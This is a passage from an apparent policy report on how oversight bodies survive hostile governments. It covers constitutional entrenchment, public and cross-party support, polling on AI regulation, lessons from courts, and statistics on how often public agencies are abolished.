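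The *Glenister* ruling did not bring back the Scorpions. The judges left the choice of institution to parliament and gave it 18 months to fix the law. Parliament's new version was still inadequate, and in 2014 the court struck out parts of it, including the police minister's power to dismiss the head of the Hawks. Weeks later the minister suspended the head anyway. A court found the suspension unlawful, but the head left in 2015. Parliament did not create a permanent anti-corruption directorate inside the prosecuting authority until 2024, roughly 15 years after the Scorpions closed.

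The ruling protected a function rather than a named organisation, which is more flexible and would suit a field that changes fast. But that protection was delayed for years while the function's defenders argued about what "adequate independence" meant, and by then the Scorpions' investigators had long since found other jobs.

The Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in government, is better protected. The constitution establishes the office and gives its head a single seven-year term. The head can be removed only for misconduct, incapacity or incompetence, and only if two-thirds of the National Assembly agree.

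Thuli Madonsela was Public Protector from 2009 to 2016. In 2014 she found that Zuma, by then president, had improperly benefited from state spending on his private home at Nkandla, and told him to repay part of it. He resisted, and ANC members of parliament backed him. In 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled unanimously that the Public Protector's remedies are binding unless a court sets them aside, and Zuma paid. Some ANC politicians attacked Madonsela fiercely, but the party held 249 of 400 seats, 18 short of the number it needed to remove her. She finished her term with a report on Zuma's links to a wealthy business family.

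The constitution gave weaker protection when it came to choosing her successor. Only 60 per cent of the assembly has to recommend a new Public Protector, and the ANC had that many seats on its own, though most opposition parties also supported its choice, Busisiwe Mkhwebane. Courts overturned several of her reports, and in 2019 the Constitutional Court upheld a finding that she had not been honest in her litigation. The removal rule protected her too, and the assembly did not dismiss her until September 2023, by 318 votes to 34, about a month before her term was due to end.

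### Do constitutional clauses fail when they are needed?

Sceptics argue that constitutional protection works only against governments that pose little danger, because a government determined to remove its critics will either win enough seats to change the constitution or ignore it. The cases of Hungary and Tunisia seem to support this argument.

But many governments that want to silence an oversight body lack a two-thirds majority, which is rare in most democracies. Poland's Law and Justice party, which governed from 2015, was as hostile to independent institutions as Fidesz but held only 235 of 460 seats. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Electoral Mandates* (2018) cites the legal scholars Laurent Pech and Kim Lane Scheppele, who observed that Poland's government had to violate its constitution to do what Hungary's could do by amendment.

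Poland's constitution guarantees the post of human rights ombudsman. When Adam Bodnar held it, the government cut his budget and attacked him in public, but he served his full five-year term. The ombudsman statute let him stay on until a successor took office, and he remained for another ten months, until the government's allies on the Constitutional Tribunal struck that rule down. The opposition controlled the Senate, which had to approve a successor, so the government finally had to accept a compromise candidate.

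| Target | Government's seats | Votes needed to abolish or remove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's ombudsman, 2011 | 68% | Two-thirds | Merged |
| Hungary's president, 2026 | 71% | Two-thirds | Removed |
| South Africa's Scorpions, 2008 | 74% | Simple majority | Disbanded |
| South Africa's Public Protector, 2014–2016 | 62% | Two-thirds | Served full term |
| Poland's ombudsman, 2015–2021 | 51% | Two-thirds | Served full term and ten months more |

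In all five cases, the number of seats predicts the result. The Scorpions case is the least informative, because the ANC could also have passed a constitutional amendment in 2008, so a clause might only have made the vote more embarrassing. The sample also leaves out governments that wanted to abolish a constitutional body but gave up because they lacked the votes. Such cases rarely make the news, so the record makes constitutional clauses look weaker than they are.

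The claim therefore holds for governments with two-thirds of the seats, but not for the more common governments with 51 to 66 per cent. So a constitutional clause protects a body better under a proportional electoral system than under one like Hungary's, which gives the winner many extra seats.

Requiring two votes on a constitutional change with an election in between, as Sweden normally does, would also help. Under that rule, Hungary could not have adopted its new constitution before the spring of 2014, by which time Fülöp would have served nearly all of his six-year term. The rule would not have protected the office permanently, since Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats again that year.

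Constitutional wording may have protected Hungary's deputy ombudsman for future generations, a post that has now existed for almost 15 years. Article 30 of the Fundamental Law states that the deputies protect the interests of future generations, so no government could drop the post without an amendment. What happened to other Hungarian bodies gives this argument some support. The ombudsman's office absorbed the police complaints board in 2020 and the Equal Treatment Authority in 2021. Ordinary statutes had created both, and neither left behind a deputy of its own.

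The majority that wrote Article 30 had also abolished the stronger office, and it could have left future generations out of the article. The clause records that majority's decision to keep a weaker post, so it can't have caused the decision. Fidesz later amended the constitution fifteen times, and in most of those years it could have deleted the reference. It had little reason to, because the deputy cost little, could do nothing important without the Commissioner and had supporters in every party. The clause probably helped a little, by making it awkward to leave the post empty and by giving the Constitutional Court a text to apply.

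The new constitution will be a better test, because its drafters have no stake in the 2011 wording. They could drop the deputy, keep the clause as it is, or restore a separate ombudsman with power to go to court. Keeping the clause may only mean that nobody objects to it. If they restore the separate office, the words about future generations will have helped its supporters make their case.

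## Public support as protection

A government with two-thirds of the seats can rewrite any clause that protects an oversight body, but it still has to stand for re-election. Public support for the body might therefore deter the government from abolishing it even when the law can't. How well this works depends on who supports the body and what they would do to defend it.

### Four kinds of support

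Advocates who say that a body "has public support" may mean general approval, the salience of its issue, an organised constituency or cross-party support. General approval is the easiest to measure, because a pollster can ask whether people like the idea. It is also the easiest to give, because saying yes does not commit people to anything. An organised constituency is harder to build, but it can be tiny compared with the electorate.

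A body can easily have one kind of public support without the others. The Office of Technology Assessment had defenders in both parties in 1995, but too few members of Congress relied on its reports, and it closed. The companies whose models CAISI tests are an organised constituency for it, but they have less reason to defend its right to publish. The protests in Ontario over a language commissioner, and the donations that let an Australian climate body carry on as a charity, came from people who already cared about those bodies.

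The different kinds of public support also help against different attacks. General approval is most useful against open repeal, which attracts news coverage. Probably only an organised constituency will notice a vacant post or a late budget. Cross-party support makes the next government less likely to want to attack the body in the first place.

### From approval to deterrence

The argument that public support protects a body has four steps:

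1. Citizens know that the body exists.
2. They value what it does.
3. They notice when a government attacks it.
4. They make the government pay for the attack, usually at the next election.

A government that expects all this leaves the body alone. Cases where the deterrent worked are hard to find in the record because no one tried to abolish the body.

Public support often fails to protect an oversight body because too few people know about it. Hungary's ombudsman dealt directly with the public, which few such bodies do, yet in its first 18 months it received only about one complaint for every 24,000 Hungarians. People may also value a cause without connecting it to the body, or think that another office could do the same work. Attacks are easy to miss, because a government can leave a post empty without announcing anything. Even voters who are angry about an attack have only one vote, and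 they must weigh the oversight body against taxes, hospitals and schools.

A government may lose few votes by defunding an AI testing body that most voters approve of. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of voters approve of the body, one in ten of those know it exists, a third of those hear that the government has ended its funding, and one in ten of those change their vote because of it. The government would lose about 27 voters in every 10,000. It would lose only seven more if approval rose to 100 per cent, but another 27 if twice as many supporters knew of the body. Advocates who can already count on high approval should therefore focus on making the body known.

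An organised constituency can skip most of these steps. Its members already know the body, track its vacancies, and can call journalists and legislators the same day. A few hundred such people may protect a small agency better than millions who vaguely approve of it.

### Evidence from institutions for future generations

Jones and colleagues compared institutions for future generations in six countries. They concluded that legitimacy and public support are key to whether such an institution lasts, and that its powers should be proportionate to its perceived legitimacy. They found that all the successful institutions began with strong backing from civil society, and that institutions were more likely to endure where campaign groups kept up that backing and made the public aware of the issue. For Britain, they recommended starting with an all-party parliamentary group (an informal club of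 legislators from different parties) and working up to a formal committee.

Finland fits their claim well. Its Committee for the Future began with wide public and cross-party support, in a country that already had a community of futures researchers. Hungary is harder to reconcile with the claim, because its ombudsman also began with support from every party and from campaign groups but lost the separate office within four years. Jones and colleagues suggest that the Hungarian public may not have known or cared enough about the issue to prevent this.

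They may be right, but they had no polls to show it. Without a separate measure of support, the claim risks becoming circular, since one can always say that a body that closed must have lacked support. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures has lasted without much outreach to ordinary citizens, which also counts against a general rule. It seems safer to claim only that public support matters where governments change and where the body annoys them.

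The people Averchenkova and colleagues interviewed in March and April 2026 stressed cross-party support more than any other protection, and it may be achievable. One interviewee thought the cause can appeal to the centre-left as social justice, to centrists as effective government and to the right as long-term competitiveness.

To win people over, several recommended talking about listeners' own descendants instead of an abstract group, and starting from present concerns such as jobs, housing or health. One described placing an empty chair at events to represent the great-great-grandchildren of those attending. Another warned against presenting the whole subject as a climate issue, because people would group it with everything else about climate.

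Interviewees who have spent years advocating for these bodies are likely to believe that advocacy works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Cross-party support may also partly result from a body's behaviour, since it is easy for every party to like an office that never causes it trouble. Still, the interviewees' emphasis on cross-party support makes sense, because a body that both main parties accept doesn't need voters to defend it after each election.

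Graham Smith proposes attaching citizens' panels to these bodies to build legitimacy. Political scientists call these panels deliberative mini-publics. Organisers choose the members by lot so that they roughly resemble the population, and the members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Averchenkova and colleagues found support for the general idea in interviews, where two people credited the Welsh national conversation of 2014 with giving communities a sense of ownership.

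Citizen panels are better at making a body's advice legitimate than at making the body known. A panel would answer one of the complaints that ended the Israeli office. Yariv Levin objected to arguing with an appointed oracle, and he would have found it more awkward to say the same about a hundred ordinary Israelis. But only the panel's members learn directly what the body does. Most other citizens will hear about it only if the press covers the panel or the government has to respond to it in public.

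### A survey about bodies that don't exist yet

In *Potential Institutions for Future Generations*, Fairbrother (2024) surveyed people in Sweden, Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria and the United States about ten possible institutions. The figure of more than 75 per cent support that advocates often quote comes from this survey, although not all ten ideas were popular.

An expert council was the favourite in five countries and came fourth in the United States. People also liked parliamentary seats for members under 35, a rule that legislators debate how a law affects future generations, and a right to sue the government on those generations' behalf. Lowering the voting age to 15 and making future generations pay for policies that benefit them were the least popular ideas everywhere. An ombudsman, the option closest to the old Hungarian office, was not among the overall favourites.

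The survey's results are encouraging for cross-party support. Left-wing respondents were clearly more favourable only in Sweden. Italy showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and in the United States right-wing respondents were more favourable. Age, income and education made little consistent difference.

Trust in institutions mattered more. Fairbrother combined people's trust in nine kinds of institution, including parliament, the police, the news media, universities and the United Nations. People with more trust were more supportive of the new bodies, and the gap was largest in the United States, Brazil and India. This is a problem for the theory of deterrence, because parliament may be what attacks those bodies. Their supporters also tend to trust parliament, so they would have to side with one trusted institution against another.

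Fairbrother also ran an experiment in which each respondent saw one of four randomly chosen messages before answering. One warned that representing future generations would probably mean paying more now. The others mentioned catastrophic risks, the sacrifices of earlier generations, or climate change. None of the messages had a detectable effect on support.

Reassuringly, reminding people of the price did not reduce their support. But Fairbrother acknowledges that the messages may have been too weak to have an effect, and people who hardly react to any argument may not have thought much about the subject. The result also gives little support to the interviewees' confidence in framing, though a sentence in a questionnaire is a much weaker form of framing than an empty chair in a room.

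The samples in Fairbrother's survey were not fully representative, so comparisons between countries are uncertain. A bigger limitation is that the survey measured support for creating bodies, not for defending them, and respondents never had to choose between a body and anything else they wanted. To test whether people would defend a body, a pollster would have to tell them that the party they voted for plans to close it, and ask whether they would vote differently.

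### Polls on AI oversight

Large majorities want governments to regulate AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and found strong agreement in every country that AI requires regulation. Political ideology and trust in government made no difference. That differs from Fairbrother's result, perhaps because supporting rules on companies takes less faith than supporting a new institution.

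American polls on AI regulation differ considerably in wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that safety standards could slow development, while Napolitan News Service (2026) mentioned competition with China in its question. In *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, had voters choose between pairs of policies. Two autumn surveys had simpler questions about the amount of regulation: Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026).

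| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service | 1,000 registered voters, March 2026 | Which is riskier: limited regulation, or strict rules that might let China lead? | 43% limited, 33% strict, 23% unsure |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Should government review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
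| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, September 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Navigator Research | Americans, October 2026 | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | 2,980 Americans, October 2026 | Is the government doing too little to regulate AI? | 76% too little |

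Support for regulation is lowest when pollsters ask people to weigh it against losing to China. It falls much less when the trade-off is slower AI development, probably because many people would welcome that anyway. In a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64 per cent thought AI was moving too quickly (summarised in Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Majorities of both parties support AI regulation, but support is stronger among Democrats. In the survey by Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 86 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans said the government was doing too little. Navigator found a smaller gap, with 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanting more regulation. A year earlier, CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that majorities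 of both parties supported five proposals before Congress, even though respondents found the argument that rules harm innovation somewhat persuasive.

Agreement among voters could still turn into a dispute between parties. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI among voters in September 2026. The AP-NORC poll, taken the same month among all adults, found the parties nearly level, with 23 per cent trusting the Democrats on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. If Democrats do become the party voters trust on AI, an oversight body may face a greater risk of abolition even as it becomes more popular, because Republicans will start to see it as a Democratic project.

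Voters still give AI much less priority than the approval figures suggest. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten registered voters in a May 2026 Fox News poll called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. But when Navigator asked people in October to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, only 21 per cent included AI, against 61 per cent for inflation and 41 per cent for healthcare. AI's share had tripled from 7 per cent in December 2025, putting it level with crime and taxes.

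The polls contain much less about particular bodies. Navigator let people choose up to three groups they would most trust to regulate AI. Nearly half picked independent experts outside government and industry, a third picked a new federal agency, and 21 per cent picked AI companies. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Most of these questions describe a hypothetical agency, although a federal testing centre, CAISSI, has existed since 2023. It is not a regulator, so the pollsters had some reason to leave it out. They may also have assumed that hardly anyone would recognise it, especially since it has had three names in three years.

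*UK AI Compass* does mention Britain's institute by name, and 78 per cent want "the AI Security Institute, or similar" to have real powers. Someone who had never heard of the institute could agree with that. The headline results of these polls don't show how many people know of either institute. The share is probably very small, which would put support for rules at least 60 percentage points above awareness of the bodies that now do the testing.

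British opinion also shows that approval alone can achieve little. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 3,513 people surveyed said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in the previous survey. That December, another of the institute's polls found 89 per cent support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. The day before that poll came out, the technology minister had effectively ruled out a general AI bill for the foreseeable future (Hersey, 2025, *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*), and evidently did not expect to lose many votes over it.

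### What courts can teach

Political scientists have studied public support for courts much more thoroughly than support for small agencies. Courts are a useful comparison because they too depend on others to carry out their decisions, and governments often want to weaken them.

Researchers who study courts distinguish liking a court's recent decisions from a more lasting loyalty to the court itself, which the political scientist David Easton called diffuse support. James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira measure this loyalty partly by asking whether people would do away with a court that kept making decisions most people disagreed with. Surveys on AI bodies lack a similar question. Gibson, Caldeira and Vanessa Baird compared about twenty countries and found that older courts tended to have more of this loyalty, apparently because they had pleased different groups at different times.

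Georg Vanberg, who studied Germany's Constitutional Court, argued that public support for a court deters a government from evading its rulings only if voters can tell when the government is doing so. Even a popular court is therefore in a weak position when its ruling is obscure. The same should apply to an AI evaluator, whose work is technical and partly secret. If officials quietly narrow one of its tests, the evaluator's supporters may never find out.

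Public support has protected courts from powerful leaders. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt, who had just won 46 of 48 states, asked Congress for up to six more Supreme Court justices so that the Court would stop striking down his economic laws. His party held more than three-quarters of the Senate, but the plan divided the public, and senators sent it back to committee and never passed it. In July 2017 large crowds in Poland protested against three bills on the courts, and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the government, vetoed two of them. He signed revised versions in December, so the protests delayed those two laws by about five months.

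Partisanship can override this loyalty. Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston found that Americans who dislike the Supreme Court's politics are more willing to curb its powers. After the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, Gallup found that 74 per cent of Republicans approved of the Court but only 13 per cent of Democrats did. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik estimated in 2020 that only about 3.5 per cent of American voters would realistically punish a politician for violating democratic principles. That can decide a close election, but the principles were basic ones such as fair elections and a free press. The share who would switch sides over a testing agency must be far lower.

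A new oversight body starts with much less public support than a supreme court has. Nearly everyone knows the court exists, lawyers have a professional interest in defending it, and its reputation may go back generations. An AI institute founded in 2023 has not had time to please many different groups. The research on courts therefore gives an upper limit on what public support could do for such a body in its first decade.

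### Shallow support and its temptations

As sceptics say, polls mostly show broad but shallow support for AI oversight. That support can deepen quickly, though. Lundgren and Tallberg found the strongest preference for safety over innovation among people who think AI is risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. They expect opinion to change as people experience the technology, and compare AI with nuclear power, where major events have shifted views on regulation. Attacking an evaluator soon after a serious AI accident would hurt a government politically, but in a quiet year the attack might go unnoticed. A body can prepare for this by making sure journalists and legislators know what it does before an accident happens.

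Opponents can also buy or reverse public support. In August 2025, investors and executives in the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a political campaign group with more than $100 million to help candidates who oppose strict rules. Early polls showed clear majorities for Australia's Indigenous Voice, but most voters then rejected it. Support for AI rules has so far held up better under argument. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, voters who saw a counterargument still preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8. But a pollster who favours regulation chose the counterarguments, and a real campaign would pick more effective ones.

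General public support for AI regulation protects regulation itself much better than it protects an oversight body. A clever opponent of the body would avoid arguing against safety. A government could close an AI institute while praising its purpose and hand the work to a ministry, much as British ministers left the Sustainable Development Commission's task to departments. Voters who want AI regulated but have never heard of the institute would have no reason to object.

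The most troubling objection is that a body that depends on public support may stop saying unpopular things. Averchenkova and colleagues point out that these institutions need the goodwill of the public and the media, but their job is to argue for policies that may hurt people now. Courts face the same pressure. In the spring of 1937, while Congress was still debating Roosevelt's plan to add justices, the Supreme Court began to uphold the kind of economic laws it had been striking down. Historians disagree about whether the threat caused the change, but the change made the plan look unnecessary. Tom Clark found more generally that the Court strikes down fewer laws after members of Congress introduce more bills to curb it.

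An AI evaluator would be tempted to publicise flaws in foreign models, which are popular targets, and to say less about flaws in a product that millions of voters use every day. It could reduce this temptation by committing in advance to publish every result in the same form on a fixed date. If it has a citizens' panel, the panel could help choose what to test but should have no say over the findings. The evaluator would also benefit from seeking supporters among hospitals, insurers and security teams, who need to know which systems fail and would be worse off if it began adjusting its findings to please anyone.

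## Performance, power and survival in systematic comparisons

Hospitals and insurers will defend an AI evaluator only if they trust its findings, so public support depends partly on how well an oversight body does its job. Many people who run these bodies hope that good work also protects a body directly, because a government that closes one with a strong record has to explain why.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has developed this idea furthest, in studies of how American agencies won the freedom to use their own judgement. He argues that an agency's power depends on its reputation, which he and George Krause define as beliefs about an organisation's "capacities, intentions, history, and mission" held by several audiences (quoted in Greasley and Hanretty, 2014, *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*). Legislators, companies, scientists and journalists watch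 the same agency and want different things from it. A politician who attacks an agency that most of these audiences trust will have to answer to all of them.

Carpenter's best-known example is the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines in the United States. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer there, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the manufacturer's safety data inadequate. The drug, already on sale in Europe, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them in the United States. Kelsey became a national hero, and in 1962 Congress gave the agency stronger powers.

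Greasley and Hanretty add that these beliefs attach to a particular named agency. When a government merges or renames the agency, the successor has to earn them again, which is a real loss for a body renamed as often as CAISSI.

### Invisible successes and real enemies

Kelsey's success was visible because other countries had approved the drug. Prevention rarely allows such a clear comparison. If an evaluator persuades a company to fix an AI model before release, nobody can point to the accident that would have happened. Companies also tend to release a model in many countries at once, so there may be no country that got the unfixed version. The evaluator's best substitute for a comparison is to publish the flaw after the company fixes it, which requires a right to publish.

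Agencies also make enemies by doing effective work. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a research office in the US Department of Agriculture, annoyed members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices and Southern conservatives with a study of a Mississippi community that touched on race. Lewis (2002) recounts in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that Dwight Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished the bureau soon after taking office and gave its work to two other services.

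Britain's Food Standards Agency ran into both problems. The government set it up in 2000 after a decade of food scares. It declined to support ministers' claims that organic food was healthier, and it disappointed campaigners by not backing their claims against genetically modified food. After the 2010 election, newspapers reported that the new coalition might abolish it. The coalition kept it but took away its responsibility for food labelling, on which it had argued against retailers' interests, and for checking that food matched its label. The value of those checks became obvious only after the agency had lost them, when horse meat turned up in ready meals sold as beef in 2013. The National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to the 2010 changes.

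People also disagree about how to respond to an agency's bad record. In 1950 and 1951, Congress investigated how the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, chose its borrowers. Both parties concluded that outsiders had too much influence over its loans. Democrats wanted to put a single administrator in charge, while Republicans called the agency part of an "influence racket" and wanted to abolish it. A clean record would have helped the agency.

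### Long life with little power

Finland's Committee for the Future is the oldest surviving example of a body that governments have little reason to resent. It assesses the effects of new technologies, responds to the government's report on the future, sends opinions to other committees and chooses its own long-term topics, often looking 20 to 50 years ahead. It cannot delay a bill, take a complaint from a citizen or go to court.

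The committee has very little legal basis either. Rose classed it as one of six internal advisory bodies, whose members mostly hold other posts in parliament or government, and found that none of the six had a basis in statute. The committee had nonetheless lasted 30 years by 2022, longer than any guardian.

The Finnish committee may have survived because Finland usually has broad coalitions and every party has seats on the committee, rather than because it is weak. Its long life also doesn't show that it changes many decisions. A similar committee on AI could keep legislators well informed, but it could not replace a body that can test a model.

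Among Rose's 25 institutions for future generations, the types with weaker legal foundations have survived more often. Four of the nine guardians, which have the strongest legal basis on average, were still working in 2022, compared with four of the six internal advisory bodies and eight of the ten stakeholder councils. Stakeholder councils give seats to groups such as employers, unions, environmental organisations and universities. If type made no difference to survival, the survival rate of stakeholder councils would still exceed that of guardians by at least this much about one time in eight.

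Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development is the most interesting of these councils because it has lasted since 1997 and has a hard power. The government must give reasons if it rejects one of the council's recommendations, of which there were 15 in 2022. Six of the council's 24 voting members come from employers' associations and six from trade unions, so a government that closed it would offend both groups. No guardian has an organised constituency like this built into its membership.

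### Eight guardians and a 21-point index

A popular explanation for the fate of the Israeli and Hungarian offices is that they were too strong. Rose calls this the inverted bootstrap objection. The original objection held that politicians would never create a strong guardian, while the inverted version predicts that they will close it once it uses its powers. Based on earlier work, he also predicts that surviving offices may have constitutional protection, public and cross-party support, moderate powers, and closer ties to government or parliament.

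To test these ideas, Rose compared eight guardians, four of which had ended. He left out a ninth, a Welsh commissioner whose post was a stopgap. He gave each guardian one point for each feature that adds to its formal capacity to influence decisions. The maximum is 21 points, with ten for its instruments, five for the stages of policymaking it can reach, three for its access to branches of government and three for its legal basis.

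The measure of strength includes legal basis, which makes it harder to tell whether strong powers and a strong legal basis have different effects. The table therefore also gives each score without the legal points.

| Guardian | Score | Score without legal basis | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary: Ombudsman | 19 | 16 | Ended |
| Israel: Commissioner | 15 | 13 | Ended |
| Hungary: Deputy Commissioner | 13 | 10 | Active |
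| Wales: Commissioner | 12 | 10 | Active |
| France: Council | 6 | 5 | Ended |

The guardians in Canada, Malta and the United Kingdom fall between those in France and Wales. Rose concludes that guardians with medium powers survive best, since the two strongest and the weakest all ended.

The evidence that strength endangers a guardian is thin. Rose counts a guardian as strong if it has a statute and at least one hard power, as the Hungarian ombudsman and the Israeli and Welsh guardians do. Two of those three were closed, compared with two of the other five. If four closures were picked at random from the eight guardians, at least two would be strong ones half the time. The histories of the Israeli and Hungarian offices are better evidence than this count, because legislators complained about the Israeli office's interference and a new majority removed the Hungarian office's power to sue.

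The evidence that medium strength is safest is slightly stronger. If four of the eight bodies had closed at random, the probability that the closures included the two highest scorers and the lowest would be 5/70, or about 0.07. But earlier writers had predicted only that strong guardians would fail, and Rose notes that their theory does not explain why weak ones failed too. The medium-strength pattern was noticed only after the results were known, so it needs to be tested on new cases.

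Legal basis gives a slightly clearer contrast. Both guardians that rested on secondary law ended, compared with two of the six that had a statute or a link to the constitution. Eight guardians make 28 possible pairs, and six of those pairs consist of two guardians that ended. If the four failures were random, the probability that they included both secondary-law guardians would therefore be 6/28, or about 0.21. If the two Hungarian offices are counted as a single body that survived in a weaker form, there are seven guardians and three failures, and the probability falls to 3/21, or about 0.14, so chance remains a plausible explanation under either count.

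The guardians in Malta and the United Kingdom have the same score, which makes them useful to compare. Malta's had a statute and stayed open after power changed hands in 2013, while the British commission had none and closed within a year of a change of government. But the British commission was also larger and assessed ministers' work, so closing it saved more money and spared the government more criticism.

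More cases would reduce the role of chance, but the comparison has other weaknesses too:

- The index gives one point for public outreach and one for the power to delay a law, though politicians plainly care much more about the delay.
- All four closures came close to a change of government, but some of the survivors had hardly faced one. Hungary's deputy served under a single governing party from 2012 to 2026, and Labour led the Welsh government for that office's first decade.
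- The guardians differ in country, size, budget and independence all at once, so several explanations fit equally well.

Rose reaches a mixed verdict on legal entrenchment. A constitutional link did not save the Hungarian ombudsman from a majority large enough to change the constitution, but no guardian without a statute survived. He is also cautious about support. It seems to help a guardian get started, but it is not always necessary, because one member of parliament made the case for the Israeli office and the public came to support it only later. That later support did not prevent the office's closure. Broad agreement at the founding didn't save either strong office, but Rose thinks continuing cross-party support may well help, because closures closely follow changes of government.

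He gives most weight to a balance between independence and dependence, which he sees in all four survivors. The two most independent guardians ended, while the Hungarian and Canadian officeholders each have a superior and the Welsh and Maltese ones need the government's money. Dependence on ministers may make it harder for an oversight body to criticise them, but the body can depend on another institution instead. Canada's commissioner works inside the office of the Auditor General, which is independent of the government. A new AI oversight body could likewise accept an older watchdog as its superior and gain some of that watchdog's protection.

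### How often public agencies end

Researchers who study ordinary agencies have hundreds of cases to work with. They usually measure the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency still alive at the start of a year ends during that year:

hazard rate = agencies that end during the year ÷ agencies alive at its start = 4 ÷ 100 = 4 per cent

A kind of agency with a hazard ratio of 0.5 faces half the yearly risk, which here is 2 per cent instead of 4. After ten years, about 82 of 100 agencies would survive at 2 per cent, compared with 66 at 4 per cent.

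The view that government agencies hardly ever die, which was standard for decades, rested mainly on a 1976 book by Herbert Kaufman that understated how often they end. Kaufman compared the agencies in American executive departments in 1923 and 1973, and counted 421 in all, of which 27 had ended. But 246 of them did not exist in 1923, so the fairer figure is 27 out of 175, or 15 per cent in fifty years. Even that is too low, because his count missed the short-lived agencies that started after 1923 and closed before 1973.

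Lewis corrected this by tracing every agency he could find that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997. Of these 426 agencies, 251 (about 59 per cent) had ended by 1997. He used a Cox model, a statistical method that compares the risk of ending among agencies of the same age while allowing for other differences, such as war or unemployment.

Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action. The risk of termination rose by about two-thirds when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency began. It roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress. The risk was highest when an agency had been created under one party's full control and the other party then took full control. Lewis estimates that it more than tripled in that case.

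Lewis counted an agency as ended if it closed, or if its name, location and functions all changed together. His figures therefore include reorganisations in which most of the staff kept working. They don't measure weakening, so an agency with no money for new work or no active leader counts as surviving until it formally ends. He also excluded purely advisory bodies, which are the closest American equivalents of most guardians.

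On this measure, guardians are not unusually fragile. Lewis's agencies ended at a rate of about 3.9 per cent a year. In Rose's comparison, the four guardians that ended had lasted 5.5 years on average, and the four survivors had reached an average of 15 years by the end of 2023. That is four closures in 82 years of service, or about 4.9 per cent a year. With so few closures, the true rate could be from about 1 to 12 per cent. But the closure of half the guardians is less alarming than it sounds, because roughly half of public agencies close within a couple of decades.

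### The dangerous years

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used a revised version of the same data to study how an agency's risk of being ended changes with age. Of the 398 agencies in their sample, 227 ended. One older theory held that an agency is in most danger at birth, before it has won allies. Theories in which founders protect an agency against their successors imply that it is safest at birth, while its founders still govern.

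Carpenter and Lewis proposed that politicians learn about agencies from rare public failures, such as a scandal or a disaster. Closing an agency is hard to undo, so politicians have reason to wait for more evidence. Few agencies fail publicly in their first year or two, so the risk of abolition starts low. It rises as failures accumulate, then falls because most of the remaining agencies have proved themselves.

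A simple calculation shows why a good record helps. Suppose a sound agency has a public failure once in 20 years on average and a badly run one has a failure once in four years. A politician begins by thinking the agency equally likely to be either. If it fails once in its first year, the probability that it is badly run rises to about 80 per cent. If it has had only one failure after ten years, the probability is about 40 per cent, because a badly run agency would probably have had more by then. (The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows the model.)

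The data fit this account fairly well. The risk began low, peaked at about five years and then declined unevenly. In some of the fitted models, the peak came as late as 12 years. A second bump at 28 years may mean little, since few agencies in the sample were that old. The pattern remained after Carpenter and Lewis allowed for changes in party control, although they could not rule out every other explanation, such as rising running costs. They also did not test directly whether closures follow soon after failures.

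The American and British AI institutes will both turn five in November 2028, the month of the next American presidential election. The average history of other agencies can't predict what will happen to either institute, but it suggests that an agency is still at risk after surviving its first change of government.

Under the learning model, an evaluator benefits from avoiding visible failure, whether or not it does good work. An evaluator that tests and publishes little will seldom make a public mistake. A more active one will sometimes clear an AI model that later causes harm, and people will remember that case better than the flaws it caught. An evaluator can reduce this risk by saying in advance how many serious flaws it expects to miss.

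Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was high, although ministers often say they are closing a body to save money. Closing an agency has immediate costs, such as severance pay and the transfer of its programmes. In 1996 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that abolishing her department would save little. She cited an official study of earlier proposals that found savings of only $3.5 million, from removing her own office and staff.

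### Power over companies and power over ministers

Britain is a harder test for legal protection because its statutes are easier to change. Greasley and Hanretty followed 723 British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. Of these, 420 ended, a rate of about 7 per cent a year.

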